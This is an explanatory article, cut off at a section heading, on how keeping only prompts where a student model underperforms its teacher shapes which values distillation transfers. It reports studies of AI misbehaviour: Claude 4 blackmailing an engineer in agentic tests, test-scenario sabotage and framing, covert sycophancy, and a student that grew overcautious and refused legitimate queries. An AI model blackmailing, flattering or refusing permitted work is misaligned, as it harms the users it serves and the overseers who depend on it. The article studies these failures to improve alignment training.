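# Disagreement-driven data selection and which values survive alignment transfer from teacher to student

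## Background: training a student model on a teacher's aligned responses

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers first used it to compress a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. They now also use it to pass on behaviour, for example by training a student on the responses of a teacher that answers honestly and declines to help with harm. The student usually has some behaviour of its own before this training, and part of it may already be as good as the teacher's. Developers therefore have a reason to compare the two models prompt by prompt and keep only the prompts where the student does worse. This rule is a form of disagreement-driven data selection, and it determines which of the teacher's values appear in the training examples.

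### Fine-tuning and alignment data

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Pre-training sets the weights using an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of chosen examples. For an assistant, these are mostly prompts paired with the responses the developer wants.

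Alignment data are fine-tuning examples whose responses show the values a developer wants. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. A user confesses to cheating on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them. In the poor response, the assistant says she will if the user is truly sorry. In the good response, the assistant is also sympathetic, but admits that it cannot predict her reaction and offers some general thoughts on rebuilding trust. OpenAI objects to the first response as a white lie to ease the user's anxiety. Both replies are kind, so a judge who scored only warmth would score them about the same.

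Laboratories produce such data in bulk, mostly using models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset Anthropic made to train its Claude models, in which users ask for advice on ethically awkward problems. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more widely without human sign-off, and asks what the new threshold should be. The response gives no number and instead works through what the grid's operators would need to know first. Claude drafted these responses, then rewrote each one with reference to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should behave. In test scenarios that tempted the trained model to blackmail, sabotage or frame someone, it misbehaved 19% of the time without the rewriting step and about 1% of the time with it.

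In a second comparison, more directly relevant to data selection, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used responses that also reasoned openly about the ethics of the situation, it fell to about 3%. The assistant did the right thing in both sets, so a judge that checked only the action would have scored them alike, even though the second set reduced misbehaviour far more.

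### Three channels from teacher to student

The plainest channel is text. The developer collects the teacher's responses and trains the student to make them more probable, which is supervised fine-tuning with the teacher as author. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher response $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss that training reduces is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p_S$ is the student's probability for a token given everything before it. A token to which the student already gave probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to this sum, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore leans towards disagreement before anyone filters anything.

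*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes fine-tuning a model on samples of its own writing, where on average there is nothing to learn. The model's score on an instruction-following test still fell at every practical learning rate. The company tentatively explains that each finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so every update moves the weights slightly and the errors build up. If that is right, training on prompts where student and teacher already agree may not be harmless.

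The second channel passes on the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and argued that much of what a teacher knows lies in the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far likelier to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Their student learns from the whole list of probabilities, the "soft targets". For language models, Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the quantity to reduce at each position as the Kullback–Leibler divergence

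$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_a q(a)\,\log\frac{q(a)}{p_S(a)},$$

with $q(a)$ the teacher's probability for token $a$. It is zero exactly when the two distributions coincide.

Hinton and colleagues also ran an early test of what a student can learn about things missing from its training data. They trained a student on a teacher's soft targets for handwritten digits, but removed every image of the digit 3. The student then got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong. Most of those errors occurred because the bias that sets how readily the network guesses "3" was much too low. Once the researchers raised it, the student got 98.6% of the threes right without ever having trained on one. The student had evidently learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher attached to other digits, while the omission had distorted how often it guessed "3". Classifying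 digits is very different from learning an assistant's values, and the researchers needed test images of threes to find the correction. A single written response also contains much less of this side information than the full list of probabilities. Thinking Machines notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, but that the estimate is noisy with one response per prompt.

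Both of these channels usually train the student on text it didn't write, but in use the student has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning theory that a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's examples can, in the worst case, grow into a total error of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. On-policy distillation, the third channel, addresses this by having the student write the response and the teacher score its tokens. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) take an adjustable fraction $\lambda$ of responses from the student and the rest from a fixed dataset.

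In Thinking Machines' version, the penalty on each token is the student's log-probability minus the teacher's, which averages to zero where the two models behave identically. In the company's example, a small student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The tokens that began the wrong line of thought received heavy penalties, but the wrong final answer received none because it was predictable from the preceding tokens.

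The scoring channel works poorly for behaviour that the student never produces. Scoring a sampled token can teach the student to write it less often, but Song and Zheng point out that an alternative the teacher prefers gets little direct correction if the student gives it almost no probability. Training on the teacher's text avoids this problem because it shows the student the missing behaviour whether or not the student would have produced it. A developer who keeps or drops whole teacher responses is using the text channel.

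### What "value" means for a model

In this setting a value is a stable pattern of choices across situations, and researchers can measure it only through behaviour on test prompts. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, turn the idea into a formula. For a topic $T$, such as immigration, they take a set of prompts $X_T$, sample responses from the model, and have a classifier give the probability that each response supports, opposes or stays neutral on the matter. The model's value on the topic is the average:

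$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_T,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big], \qquad s \in \{\text{support},\ \text{neutral},\ \text{oppose}\}.$$

They used 50 questions on each of 11 topics and five responses to each question. The average covers only the prompts chosen, so a different set might give a different value.

Bhatia and colleagues then tracked these averages during training. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model, its probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, almost entirely within the first 9% of training steps. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, it became more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. Later training on pairs of better and worse responses did little to change the values set by fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this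 to the two responses in each pair mostly expressing the same values. The mix of fine-tuning examples therefore has a considerable effect on a model's values, and a selection rule changes that mix.

We can describe a model's values without implying that it has an inner life. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) study models' dispositions to choose one thing over another, which they say lets them avoid the question of whether AIs are conscious. They had 20 models choose one of two tasks and then carry it out. All 20 tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, a pattern the researchers call covert sycophancy. A test that gives a model one question and grades the reply would miss this pattern, because it lies in which question the model chooses.

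Results also depend on how researchers pose the questions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that 24 language models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. The two correlated much more strongly when the models could decline to take a side in the abstract questions. When the models could also decline in the scenarios, many consistently declined, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

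To select data, a judge has to score the responses. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a typical setup at OpenAI, in which a grader model rates each response to 596 short test conversations from 1 to 7, with a pass mark of 6. Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view and note that the prompts are simple, everyday ones without tricks. The gap is the teacher's score minus the student's score on the same prompt. On a pass-or-fail scale, two models that both pass show no gap, even if they might behave very differently under pressure.

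### Active learning, data pruning and the cost of a dropped example

Active learning is the study of how to choose which examples to label in machine learning. For example, a hospital may have a million scans and a radiologist with time to label a thousand, so an algorithm picks the scans whose labels are likely to improve the model most. A common method is to pick scans on which plausible models disagree, since labeling a scan seems wasteful if they all already give the same answer. Keeping only the prompts with a gap relies on much the same reasoning. Active learning is also known to cause sampling bias, meaning that the selected examples no longer resemble the population they are meant to represent.

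Data pruning happens later, after the data has been labeled. It discards part of a training set according to a score, aiming to lose little or no performance. A rule that drops every prompt whose gap falls below a threshold (a gap filter) is technically a pruning rule, so pruning experiments are among the closest evidence on how such a filter affects a model.

The main difference from active learning is that skipping an example normally doesn't save the cost of labeling it. In distillation, the label is the teacher's response. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "labeling" in this sense, for a teacher writing the output to a given input. Computing the gap between teacher and student normally requires that response, so the developer has already paid for it by the time the filter runs.

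Thinking Machines estimates that, for 400,000 mathematics prompts, generating the teacher's responses takes $8.5 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations and training a smaller student on them takes $3.8 \times 10^{20}$. Dropping half the prompts after the teacher has answered them would reduce the total by about 15%, but the developer would still have to run the student and the judge on every prompt to choose which half to drop. The percentage reduction is larger if the teacher's responses come from an existing dataset and don't have to be generated.

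Saving compute may therefore not be the main reason to select data. In a training run of fixed length, selection also keeps examples that repeat what the student already does from displacing ones that might correct it. Because the teacher's responses are generated before selection, the developer can restore some of the dropped ones later and would only need to train on them. An active learner lacks this option because it selects examples before getting their labels.

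### The open question

If the pool contains prompts that elicit a behaviour the student lacks, and the judge can score that behaviour, the filter keeps those prompts because they show a gap between student and teacher. The effect on behaviours the two models already share is much less clear. If both admit uncertainty equally well, for example, the filter removes the prompts about uncertainty, and the student trains on everything else with no examples of that behaviour, which may survive intact or erode.

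The comparison misses other behaviours entirely, because no prompt in the pool brings them out or because the judge does not score them. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar blind spot in Anthropic's training of Claude 4. The great majority of the alignment data was ordinary chat without tool use, and the model's willingness to blackmail an engineer appeared in tests where it acted on its own with tools. They now think the shortage of tool-use data was largely responsible. A gap filter run on a pool of similar chats would have detected neither the problem nor a good teacher's restraint in such situations, because no prompt would have brought out either one.

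Researchers do not yet know what happens to behaviours that the student and teacher already share, or that the prompts do not bring out, when the student trains only on examples where the two disagree. No one appears to have published an experiment that applies this exact rule to values and measures the result, so most claims about it have to be inferred from theory and related experiments.

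## Keeping only the prompts where the student does worse, and how that changes the mix

A developer who knows how often the student does worse than the teacher on each kind of prompt can easily calculate, before training starts, which behaviours the examples kept by the gap filter will show and in what proportions.

### From a pool of prompts to a training set

The developer has both models answer every prompt in the pool. A judge scores the two answers to each prompt $x$, and the gap is the difference:

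$$g(x) = J(x, y_T) - J(x, y_S),$$

where $y_T$ and $y_S$ are the teacher's and the student's responses and $J$ is the judge's score. The developer keeps the prompts whose gap exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and trains the student on the teacher's responses to them. Training changes the student, so for another round the developer collects new answers from it, computes new gaps and selects again.

*Distilling Instruction-following Abilities of Large Language Models with Task-aware Curriculum Planning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the closest published statement of this rule for a general-purpose assistant. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on the Alpaca dataset, with ChatGPT as the teacher, and then had the student answer the same instructions. ChatGPT also scored both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and the researchers kept only the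 pairs with a gap above 2. (Their printed formula subtracts the teacher's score from the student's, but the method only makes sense the other way round.) Most pairs had a gap of zero. A threshold of 3 or more left too little variety, while the smallest gaps might only have reflected the order in which ChatGPT read the two answers.

*Lion* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was one of several attempts that year to imitate ChatGPT with less data. The researchers used ChatGPT as the teacher, the judge and the author of new instructions. As judge, it scored the teacher's and student's answers to each instruction twice, with their order swapped, and the researchers averaged the scores. They called an instruction hard if the teacher's average was at least one point higher than the student's. ChatGPT then wrote new instructions, half modelled on hard ones and half on easy ones, and the student trained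 on those. Starting from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, the researchers added 6,000 in each of three rounds.

Jiang and colleagues wanted to reduce the average difference between teacher and student over all instructions. They justified focusing on hard instructions by arguing that these contribute most of that difference, so improving on them should lower the average. This works only if training on hard instructions does not open new gaps on easy ones. The researchers evidently saw this risk, since one of their two reasons for including easy instructions was to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new material.

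In *MoDS*, Du, Zong and Zhang (2023) used a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate a response, to select instructions. An instruction qualified if its reference response scored above one threshold and the student's own response scored below another. On their larger dataset, the thresholds were 1.0 and −1.0, so the two scores differed by more than 2 for every qualifying instruction, though the method never calculated this gap. From a total of about 214,500 instructions, they trained on 3,000 qualifying instructions and another 1,000 chosen for variety.

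In programming, tests can replace the judge. Chen, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Personalised Distillation*, gave a student with 6 billion parameters about 10,000 coding tasks and checked each attempt by running it. The student failed about 6,500 tasks. ChatGPT then tried to repair the failed attempts, and they kept the roughly 3,300 tasks where the repair passed the tests. When they repeated the process with the trained student, it failed about 4,000 tasks and they kept 1,400.

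Chen and colleagues mainly trained on the repaired code, but they also trained a version on ChatGPT's original solutions to the same tasks, which is the plain gap filter. They compared it with training on all 10,000 tasks:

| Student | Test | All tasks | Gap filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion parameters | HumanEval | 32.4% | 31.7% |
| 6 billion parameters | MBPP | 43.1% | 43.6% |
| 16 billion parameters | HumanEval | 34.0% | 36.7% |
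| 16 billion parameters | MBPP | 48.9% | 46.3% |

The percentages are the share of problems solved on the first attempt. Training on about a third of the data worked roughly as well as training on all of it, although a randomly chosen third might have done the same.

### Why most pipelines put easy prompts back

Few of these pipelines trained on gap prompts alone. Jiang and colleagues varied the ratio of hard to easy instructions for their smaller student and tested it on open-ended questions and two reasoning benchmarks. On the open-ended questions, where GPT-4 compared the student's answers with ChatGPT's, an even mix scored 93.8, against 89.6 with only hard instructions and 90.0 with only easy ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, one of the reasoning benchmarks, the even mix scored 32.0%, hard instructions alone 30.8% and easy ones alone 24.3%. Two hard instructions for every easy one did best there,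 at 33.1%. Hard instructions evidently improved reasoning, but leaving out the easy ones lowered scores on every test. The open-ended test had only 80 questions, so its smaller differences may be noise.

Yue and colleagues also brought easy examples back. In their multi-round version, the training loss has one term for the hard examples and another for those the filter had rejected, and the weight shifts towards the hard ones over the rounds. Like Jiang and colleagues, they said the student might otherwise forget basic tasks. They also changed the filter's mix of topics. They used a classifier to sort the instructions into 33 types of task, then set how often each type appeared, raising the share of mathematics, logical reasoning and coding. The multi-round version won 7.8% of comparisons on a standard test of assistants, against 7.1% for the version trained only on hard examples. The improvement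 is small, and the easy examples were only one of the differences between the two versions.

Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2LLM*, avoided the problem by keeping every example. In each round, the teacher wrote new examples modelled on the questions the student got wrong, and the researchers retrained the original model on all the data collected so far. With 100 starting examples of school mathematics, the final student solved 23.8% of test problems, compared with 14.7% when they instead continued training the previous round's student. They suggest that the repeated training overfitted the small starting set, although that run also produced only about half as many new examples.

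All these researchers were trying to improve ability, and their tests would not have shown whether a student had become less honest or more willing to help with harm. Their caution about forgetting is still informative, because a developer who simply keeps the alignment prompts where the student does worse than the teacher leaves out a safeguard that most of these researchers thought worth including.

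### Selecting without a fixed threshold

Some methods use a sliding scale instead of a threshold. *DDK* (2024) compares teacher and student by subject area during training and gradually adjusts how much data comes from each area. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) proposes prioritizing the reasoning examples on which teacher and student differ most, whereas an earlier method chose those closest to what the student would have written. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) tests disagreement as a way to choose prompts for on-policy distillation, alongside random selection and several other rules.

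*AKD* (Oulkadda and Perez, 2025) uses a sliding scale for code, but in the opposite direction. The student is trained to prefer the teacher's solution to its own. The training loss gives each solution a reward, and the margin $M$ is the teacher's reward minus the student's. Within a batch, the chance of selecting a prompt is proportional to $e^{-M}$. In a batch of three prompts with margins of 0, 1 and 2, the chances are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The teacher then writes new exercises based on the selected prompts.

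The method favours prompts with small margins because a small margin suggests that the student has not yet learned to tell the better solution from the worse. Oulkadda and Perez assume that the teacher's solution is the better one. If the student's solution is just as good, the margin may be small for that reason, and the method would then favour a prompt that a gap filter would drop. Unlike a fixed threshold, the method also gives every prompt some chance of selection.

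When Oulkadda and Perez first generated exercises directly from the hardest prompts, the new dataset was smaller and too similar to the old one. They had to add instructions telling the teacher to vary the exercises, for example by asking for ones that looked familiar but contained an unexpected change.

### Gap filters on alignment data

Jiang and colleagues note that their student was not trained on human feedback and learned to avoid harmful behaviour only by imitating ChatGPT. What it learned about refusing therefore depended on which instructions it was trained on. Other researchers have applied similar selection rules directly to data about human preferences and prohibitions.

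In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) in effect set the threshold at zero. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses, making the one people chose more probable and the one they rejected less probable. Before each pass through the data, the student answered every remaining prompt, and a reward model compared its answer with the chosen response. If the student's answer scored higher, the researchers discarded the pair. They tested this on general instructions and on Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless responses. The chosen response takes the teacher's place here, and the filter's purpose is to stop poor examples from making a student worse when it can already do better.

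Their discards are permanent, which matters for behaviour the student already shares with the data. If the student's answers to a prompt are about as good as the chosen response and outscore it half the time, the pair has a one in eight chance of surviving three rounds of filtering. The discarded pairs do not return, even if the student later gets worse at that behaviour. Jiang and colleagues instead kept every instruction in a separate pool and rescored the whole pool each round, so they could detect a new gap on an instruction that had once been easy.

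*DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026) uses disagreement to select individual tokens. It trains models to obey prohibitions that a company adds to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. An example is a rule against revealing a customer's personal data. The student writes a response, and two copies of the same teacher assign probabilities to each token in it. Only one copy sees the prohibition. At each position, *DUET* averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the copies in both directions. It keeps the 10% of tokens where the copies disagree most, along with up to two neighbours on each side, and discards the rest. Training on the remaining tokens moves the student towards the copy that sees the rule and away from the other.

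Unlike the gap filter, this method compares two teachers, so it can keep a token that the student already handles well. Li and colleagues argue that only the prohibition can make the copies disagree, because their weights are identical. However, the copy given the rule also receives a short prefix reminding it to comply and to consider carefully whether to answer or refuse, and this prefix may cause some of the disagreement.

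Discarding the agreed tokens helped with refusals. A small student's compliance with the prohibitions rose from 41.5% of tests before training to 72.3% afterwards, compared with 66.0% when it trained on all tokens. The method also has a separate loss term for legitimate queries, which does not use the disagreement between the copies. When the researchers removed that term, compliance hardly changed, at 73.0%, but the share of legitimate queries that the student answered fell from 93% to 62%, below the 79% it had answered before any training. Selecting for disagreement about prohibitions thus taught the student to refuse, but without separate training on legitimate queries it became worse at answering them. The test included only 100 legitimate queries, but a fall of 31 points is too large to attribute to chance.

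### The distribution the filter keeps

Let $p(x)$ be the chance of drawing prompt $x$ from the pool. The models' answers vary from one sample to the next, and the judge's scores may vary too, so the filter keeps $x$ with some probability $\Pr[g(x) > \tau]$. A prompt reaches the student only if it is in the pool and the filter keeps it, so we multiply the two probabilities. Dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1:

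$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\Pr[g(x) > \tau]}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\Pr[g(x') > \tau]}.$$

The denominator is the fraction of the pool that the filter keeps. It is the same for every prompt, so it cancels when we compare two kinds of prompt, $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{q(A)}{q(B)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \times \frac{k_A}{k_B},$$

where $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the fractions of each kind that the filter keeps. If it keeps 40% of one kind and 2% of another, the first becomes 20 times more common relative to the second, whatever their shares were at the start.

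Jiang and colleagues saw this kind of shift in their data. The instructions they identified as hard were much more often about mathematics, coding and other complex tasks than those in the full pool. That suited a project meant to improve reasoning.

The same arithmetic can be less desirable for values, because the formula does not account for how much a behaviour matters. A student that reliably refuses dangerous requests will have few gaps on them, so those requests almost disappear from its training data, however serious a failure would be. If a prompt's gap never exceeds the threshold, $q(x)$ is zero, and reweighting the kept examples cannot restore that prompt.

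### Five cases

If the judge only passes or fails each response, every prompt in the pool falls into one of four cases. Prompts missing from the pool are a fifth case.

| Case | Gap | What the filter does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student fails | Positive | Keeps the prompt | The teacher admits an error and the student hides it |
| Both do well | Zero | Drops the prompt | Both refuse to write a phishing email |
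| Only the teacher fails | Negative | Drops the prompt | The teacher flatters the user and the student is frank |
| Both fail | Zero | Drops the prompt | Both accept a false claim the user makes |
| The pool has no such prompt | None | Nothing | No prompt gives the models a chance to misuse a tool |

The filter is clearly useful when only the teacher fails, since training on the teacher's response would make the student worse. Morimura and colleagues wanted to prevent this. The filter is also useful when only the student fails, provided the teacher's answer is good.

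The two cases with a gap of zero are more troublesome because the gap does not distinguish them. A student that shares the teacher's honesty and a student that shares the teacher's sycophancy both appear to have nothing to learn. The comparison could therefore miss the covert sycophancy that Wang and colleagues found. The developer can tell the two cases apart from the scores themselves, which the pipeline has already collected, and then find a better teacher for the prompts that both models fail.

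When responses are scored on a graded scale, the gap between teacher and student doesn't measure how good either response is. Suppose the filter keeps a prompt only when the teacher outscores the student by more than 2 points out of 10. If the teacher scores 5 and the student 2, the filter keeps the prompt, and the student trains on a mediocre response. If the teacher scores 10 and the student 8, the filter drops the prompt even though the student could still improve. Du and colleagues prevent the first problem with a separate quality threshold, which requires a good reference response whatever the student's score.

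### A worked example with 10,000 prompts

A hypothetical pool of 10,000 prompts covers four behaviours. In 4,000 of them, a user asks for something harmful and the assistant should refuse. Another 3,000 test candour about mistakes. In 2,900, the request sounds risky but is legitimate, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and the assistant should help. The last 100 test restraint with tools, such as whether an assistant avoids changing files without permission. The student is already good at refusing and much weaker at the rest.

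| Behaviour | Prompts in pool | Share of pool | Prompts with a gap | Prompts kept | Share of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 4,000 | 40% | 2% | 80 | 4% |
| Candour about mistakes | 3,000 | 30% | 20% | 600 | 32% |
| Help with borderline requests | 2,900 | 29% | 40% | 1,160 | 61% |
| Restraint with tools | 100 | 1% | 50% | 50 | 3% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | 19% | 1,890 | 100% |

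In the full pool, refusals outnumber examples of borderline help by about 1.4 to 1. In the kept data, there are 14.5 examples of borderline help for every refusal. The student therefore learns to help with requests that sound dangerous but sees very few that it should refuse. It may still refuse as well as before, since it was already good at refusing. But both behaviours depend on the same judgement about which requests to refuse, and almost all the examples close to that boundary are now ones where the student should help. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, which had the opposite imbalance, a student trained to refuse became too reluctant to help.

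The 80 refusals that remain also differ from the 3,920 that were removed. The student got these 80 wrong, so they might mostly be disguised requests, such as a harmful question presented as part of a novel. Plain requests for help with a crime would be nearly absent. Giving the remaining refusals more weight could bring their share back to 40%, but the mix would still have almost no plain requests.

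Another limit is that a filter cannot add prompts that the pool lacks. Restraint with tools rises from 1% to almost 3% of the data, but the number of examples falls from 100 to 50. It is the student's weakest behaviour, with half of the prompts failed, yet it still has the fewest examples. The methods of Jiang and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues could add more because their teachers write new prompts modelled on the student's failures, although they need at least a few failures to start from.

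A second round can correct part of the imbalance if the developer scores the full pool again. Suppose the student got worse at refusing during the first round, so that 6% of refusal prompts now show a gap, while gaps have fallen to 10% for candour, 10% for borderline help and 20% for tools. The filter would then keep 850 prompts, of which 240 (28%) are refusals. This correction comes only after the student has got worse, and only for behaviour that both the pool and the judge cover. If the developer discarded prompts permanently, as Morimura and colleagues do, only the 80 refusals from the first round would remain available.

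### Judge errors and inflated gaps

The example so far assumes a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly reports a gap on 3% of the 3,920 refusal prompts where both models did equally well. About 118 false cases would then join the 80 true ones, and roughly 60% of the kept refusal prompts would be mistakes. For borderline help, the same error rate adds only about 52 false cases to 1,160 true ones, so around 4% of the kept prompts would be mistakes. The share of errors in the selected data is therefore highest for the behaviours where the student already matches the teacher most closely.

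If the errors are random and the teacher's refusals are good, the false cases may do no harm. They are a small random sample of the behaviour that the filter would otherwise have removed, and they might even help to preserve it. But a judge's errors often follow a pattern. A judge biased towards long answers, for instance, will score the teacher higher wherever it wrote more than the student. The student would then train on refusals selected for their length, and might learn to be long-winded without getting better at refusing the right requests.

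In several of these pipelines, the judge was not independent of the teacher. Jiang and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both used ChatGPT as both teacher and judge, so a flaw that ChatGPT missed in its own answers could have passed as good work. Chen and colleagues' tests had a similar weakness, because the expected outputs came from running ChatGPT's own solution to each coding task. If that solution contained a bug, a student that solved the task correctly could fail the test. The pipeline would then record that only the student had failed, when in fact only the teacher had.

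Even with an unbiased judge, the selected gaps look larger on average than they are. The measured gap is the true gap plus noise, and a prompt is more likely to pass the threshold when the noise is positive. Suppose the true gap is zero on every prompt and the noise is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. A threshold of one point would still keep about 16% of the prompts, and their average measured gap would be about 1.5 points.

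Part of this noise comes from sampling, since each response is only one of many that a model might have written. The 2% of refusal prompts with a gap could be 80 requests that the student always gets wrong. Or the student could have a 2% chance of failing on any of the 4,000, in which case a second run would select a mostly different set of about 80. The amount of training data would be about the same either way, but the second case would involve no particular kind of request for the student to learn about.

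A developer can tell these situations apart by sampling more than once. Chen and colleagues used one attempt per task, while the disagreement selector in *Beyond Prompt Count* uses 16 student responses per prompt. Averaging 16 independent measurements divides the standard deviation of the noise by four, but it doesn't remove a judge's consistent biases.

Inflated gaps can also make training look more effective than it was. If the developer scores the kept prompts again with fresh responses, the average gap will shrink even if the student has not changed, because the lucky and unlucky draws that got those prompts selected will mostly not recur. To measure progress, the developer needs either a baseline of fresh responses to the same prompts from the student before training, or a separate set of prompts not used in the selection.

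## What active-learning theory says about skipping examples on which models agree

A gap filter drops prompts on which two models perform about equally well. Some active-learning algorithms also skip examples on which models agree, and theorists have proved that this loses nothing. But the proofs depend on which models agree and what the algorithm does with a skipped example, and a gap filter differs on both.

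### Version spaces and the region of disagreement

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, considered an algorithm that learns to classify points as positive or negative. It chooses from a fixed set $H$ of possible classifiers, which theorists call hypotheses, and one of these classifies every point correctly. Each label the algorithm receives rules out the hypotheses that contradict it. The version space is the set of hypotheses that remain:

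$$V = \{h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every labeled point } x_i\}.$$

The region of disagreement consists of the points that at least two remaining hypotheses classify differently:

$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{x : h(x) \neq h'(x) \text{ for some } h, h' \in V\}.$$

The simplest algorithm built on these definitions is one that *Two faces of active learning* (Dasgupta, 2011) calls CAL, after its three inventors' initials. It processes points one at a time. If a point lies in the region of disagreement, CAL requests its label and removes the hypotheses that contradict that label. Otherwise it skips the point.

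Suppose that the points are numbers between 0 and 1, and that each hypothesis is a threshold. Numbers at or above the threshold are positive and the rest are negative. The correct threshold is 0.40, and seven points arrive in turn:

| Point | Thresholds still possible | Action | Label | Thresholds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 to 1 | Request | Negative | 0.20 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 to 1 | Request | Positive | 0.20 to 0.90 |
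| 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.90 | Skip | Negative (inferred) | 0.20 to 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.90 | Request | Positive | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 to 0.60 | Skip | Positive (inferred) | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.60 | Request | Negative | 0.35 to 0.60 |
| 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.60 | Request | Positive | 0.35 to 0.42 |

The remaining thresholds now disagree on only 7% of the line, so most new points will need no label. CAL requests a label only when a point is closer to the correct threshold than every earlier point on the same side. If points are equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, CAL requests about 18 labels for the first 10,000 points.

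Skipping is safe here because the correct threshold never leaves the version space. When all the remaining thresholds agree on a point, the correct one agrees too, so CAL can infer the label. The label would also add no information, because only a threshold at or below 0.10 would get the point 0.10 wrong, and the label at 0.20 has already ruled those out. Later training can't undo the agreement, because new labels only remove hypotheses.

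### Skipping when every hypothesis makes mistakes

Real data contain label errors, and often no available hypothesis labels every point correctly, so CAL could discard the best hypothesis because of a single point. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) gave the first active-learning algorithm that handles arbitrary noise. It draws a random sample from the region of disagreement and computes upper and lower bounds on each hypothesis's error rate. It removes a hypothesis only if its lower bound is above the smallest upper bound of any hypothesis. When the region has shrunk by half, the algorithm repeats the process inside the smaller region.

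This algorithm ignores the points on which all the remaining hypotheses agree, even though they may all be wrong about some of them. To see why this is harmless, write $R$ for the region of disagreement and $\bar{R}$ for everything else, and split a hypothesis's overall error into two parts:

$$\mathrm{err}(h) = P(R)\,\mathrm{err}_R(h) + P(\bar{R})\,\mathrm{err}_{\bar{R}}(h).$$

All the remaining hypotheses give the same answers in $\bar{R}$, so they make the same mistakes there and the last term is equal for all of them. Leaving it out does not change which hypothesis is best.

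Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, introduced an algorithm that keeps the skipped points by inferring their labels. It stores points with inferred labels in a set $S$ and points with requested labels in a set $T$. For each new point, it fits one hypothesis that classifies the point as positive and another that classifies it as negative. Both must match every label in $S$ and, subject to that, make as few errors as possible on $T$. The algorithm then compares their error rates on all the points so far. If the difference exceeds a margin, it infers the label given by the hypothesis with the lower error rate. Otherwise, it requests the label. With a margin of 10 percentage points, for example, it would infer the label if the error rates were 12% and 30%, but request it if they were 12% and 15%.

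The final hypothesis must match every inferred label in $S$, but it may contradict some of the labels in $T$, which could be noisy. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the best hypothesis in the class also matches all of $S$. An inferred label can differ from the one an annotator would have given, but this shifts the error of every remaining hypothesis by the same amount. Dasgupta emphasizes in his survey that the algorithm labels every point, by request or inference, so its training set stays representative. Other methods, such as *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009), let the training set become skewed and correct for it with weights.

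Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019), in *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, reduce the argument for skipping examples on which models agree to two conditions. The best hypothesis must stay among the candidates, and the labels of skipped points must not affect the difference in loss between any two candidates. Even a small change to the training objective can break these conditions. For example, the penalty for high variance that they wanted to add to the loss would have made the comparison depend on the skipped labels, so they had to choose a different penalty and redesign the algorithm around it.

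### How much can an algorithm safely skip?

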